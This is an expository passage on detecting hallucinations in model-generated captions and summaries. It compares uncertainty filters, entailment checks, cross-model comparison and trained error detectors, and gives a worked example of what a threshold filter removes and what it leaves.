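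Gabriel and Wang do not expect their score to catch falsehoods to which a model gives high probability, and they recommend adding retrieval, outside verification or human review where such errors are dangerous. They also warn that the score may not work for long text. A caption or summary contains many facts, and its first token is often "A" or "The". The closest equivalent for such text is to score the first token of each new detail, since later tokens in a hallucinated passage look almost normal.

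### What a filter removes and what it leaves

An example shows how useful an imperfect filter can be. Take 1,000 object mentions in captions, of which 55 are hallucinated, the same rate as in BUTD's unpenalised captions. Suppose an uncertainty threshold flags 80% of the hallucinated mentions and 20% of the correct ones:

| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 44 | 189 | 233 |
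| Kept | 11 | 756 | 767 |

The error rate among the remaining mentions is 11 in 767, or 1.4%, down from 5.5%. The filter also discards 189 correct mentions, more than four for each hallucination it removes.

These figures are optimistic for entropy. If scores for correct and hallucinated mentions follow bell curves of equal width, flagging 80% of hallucinated mentions and 20% of correct ones corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. Entropy's AUROC averaged about 0.72 on detailed captions by newer models. At 0.72, a threshold that flags 20% of correct mentions would catch only about 27 of the 55 hallucinations, and 3.6% of the unflagged mentions would still be hallucinated.

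There are still good reasons to use such a filter. A generator already computes the probabilities, so calculating entropy takes almost no extra computation. The filter needs labelled data to set the threshold, but not to rank the output. A system could also send the 233 flagged mentions to a person instead of deleting them. That person would find 44 errors by checking less than a quarter of the text, whereas checking the same number of mentions at random would find about 13.

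Readers may be less likely to notice the 11 hallucinations that remain of the original 55 than the ones the filter removed. The filter removed those about which the model was unsure, so a larger share of the remaining ones will be objects that fit the rest of the caption, such as a table under a vase. Readers often find text plausible when a language model can predict it easily. The effect on readers has not yet been tested directly in captioning, but the mechanism is believable. Readers may also trust captions more if they know that the system has checked them.

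Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. If the 11 remaining hallucinations have the same range of uncertainty scores as the 756 remaining correct mentions, catching each further error would mean losing about 69 correct mentions, compared with four before. The score would no longer help distinguish hallucinations from correct mentions, and any further improvement would have to come from another source of information.

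Both readings fit the same numbers. For a service showing thousands of low-risk captions a day, removing most errors with almost no downside may be enough. In a medical summary, a wrong dose stated with confidence may matter more than ten vague phrases that the filter removed. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so Simhi and colleagues propose separately reporting how many confident errors a method catches. In their tests, methods based on certainty did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on confident ones.

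### Checks that do not rely on confidence

A check can catch a confident error if it uses information that the model's probability does not already reflect, most obviously information from the source. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether one text entails another and applied it to articles and their summaries. Its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, more than twice the best figure for ROUGE. Using the classifier to choose among the outputs of four summarizers produced faithful summaries 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best single summarizer.

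That is a real gain, but more than two thirds of the summaries still contained a hallucination. Choosing the best of four candidates cannot help when all four are wrong. An entailment check can also favour summaries that just copy the article, because an article always entails its own first sentence. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the output with reference summaries.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* treats correcting names and quantities as a separate task, done after a summarizer has finished. This works with any summarizer and is simpler than writing a summary. It would suit an error like "Nigel Goldsmith", since the article gives the correct first name. It is less clearly suited to an invented event or a false relationship between two real people.

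Checking the output against the source may not be enough when the source is incomplete. Ansari and Agrahari found that retrieving a second passage made perplexity informative again in the two cases where the signal had reversed. With one passage, the distance in meaning between answer and passage was the strongest signal in those cases, though on RAGTruth it was hardly better than guessing. Xu and colleagues found that retrieval and debate among several models reduced confident errors but did not eliminate them.

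A second model can help detect these errors if it makes different mistakes. Among the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to another and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal states. For the self-consistent errors of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, a classifier using only that model's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879, while adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.845.

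Comparing models from different developers captures a broader kind of disagreement than a deep ensemble does, because these models also differ in their data and design. They are still trained on much of the same public internet text, so the comparison may not expose a popular misconception.

The generating model's internal states contain some information that its output probabilities do not. In *HACK*, classifiers trained on these states detected confident errors more reliably than certainty scores did. Giving such errors more weight in training improved the results by a few percentage points. Each classifier needs labelled errors from the model it will check, because models with the same factual knowledge often hallucinate on different questions.

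Developers can also train a separate model to mark errors in finished text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had several language models mark mistakes in mathematical solutions and trained small detectors on the combined labels. On one set of problems, their smallest detector scored 64 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, up from 10 before training. A reasoning model over 50 times its size scored 55. The detector does not use the confidence of the model that wrote the text, so in principle confident mistakes are no harder for it to find. However, Min and colleagues tested it on reasoning, and a detector for captions or summaries would have to learn to compare text with a source.

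Where a system applies these checks matters as much as which check it uses. To save money, systems often run the expensive check only on uncertain output, which leaves every confident error unexamined. In the example of 1,000 mentions, all 11 confident errors would remain. Suppose a check against the photograph also catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct mentions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's confidence. Running it on the 767 unflagged mentions would leave about two errors but flag another 151 correct mentions.
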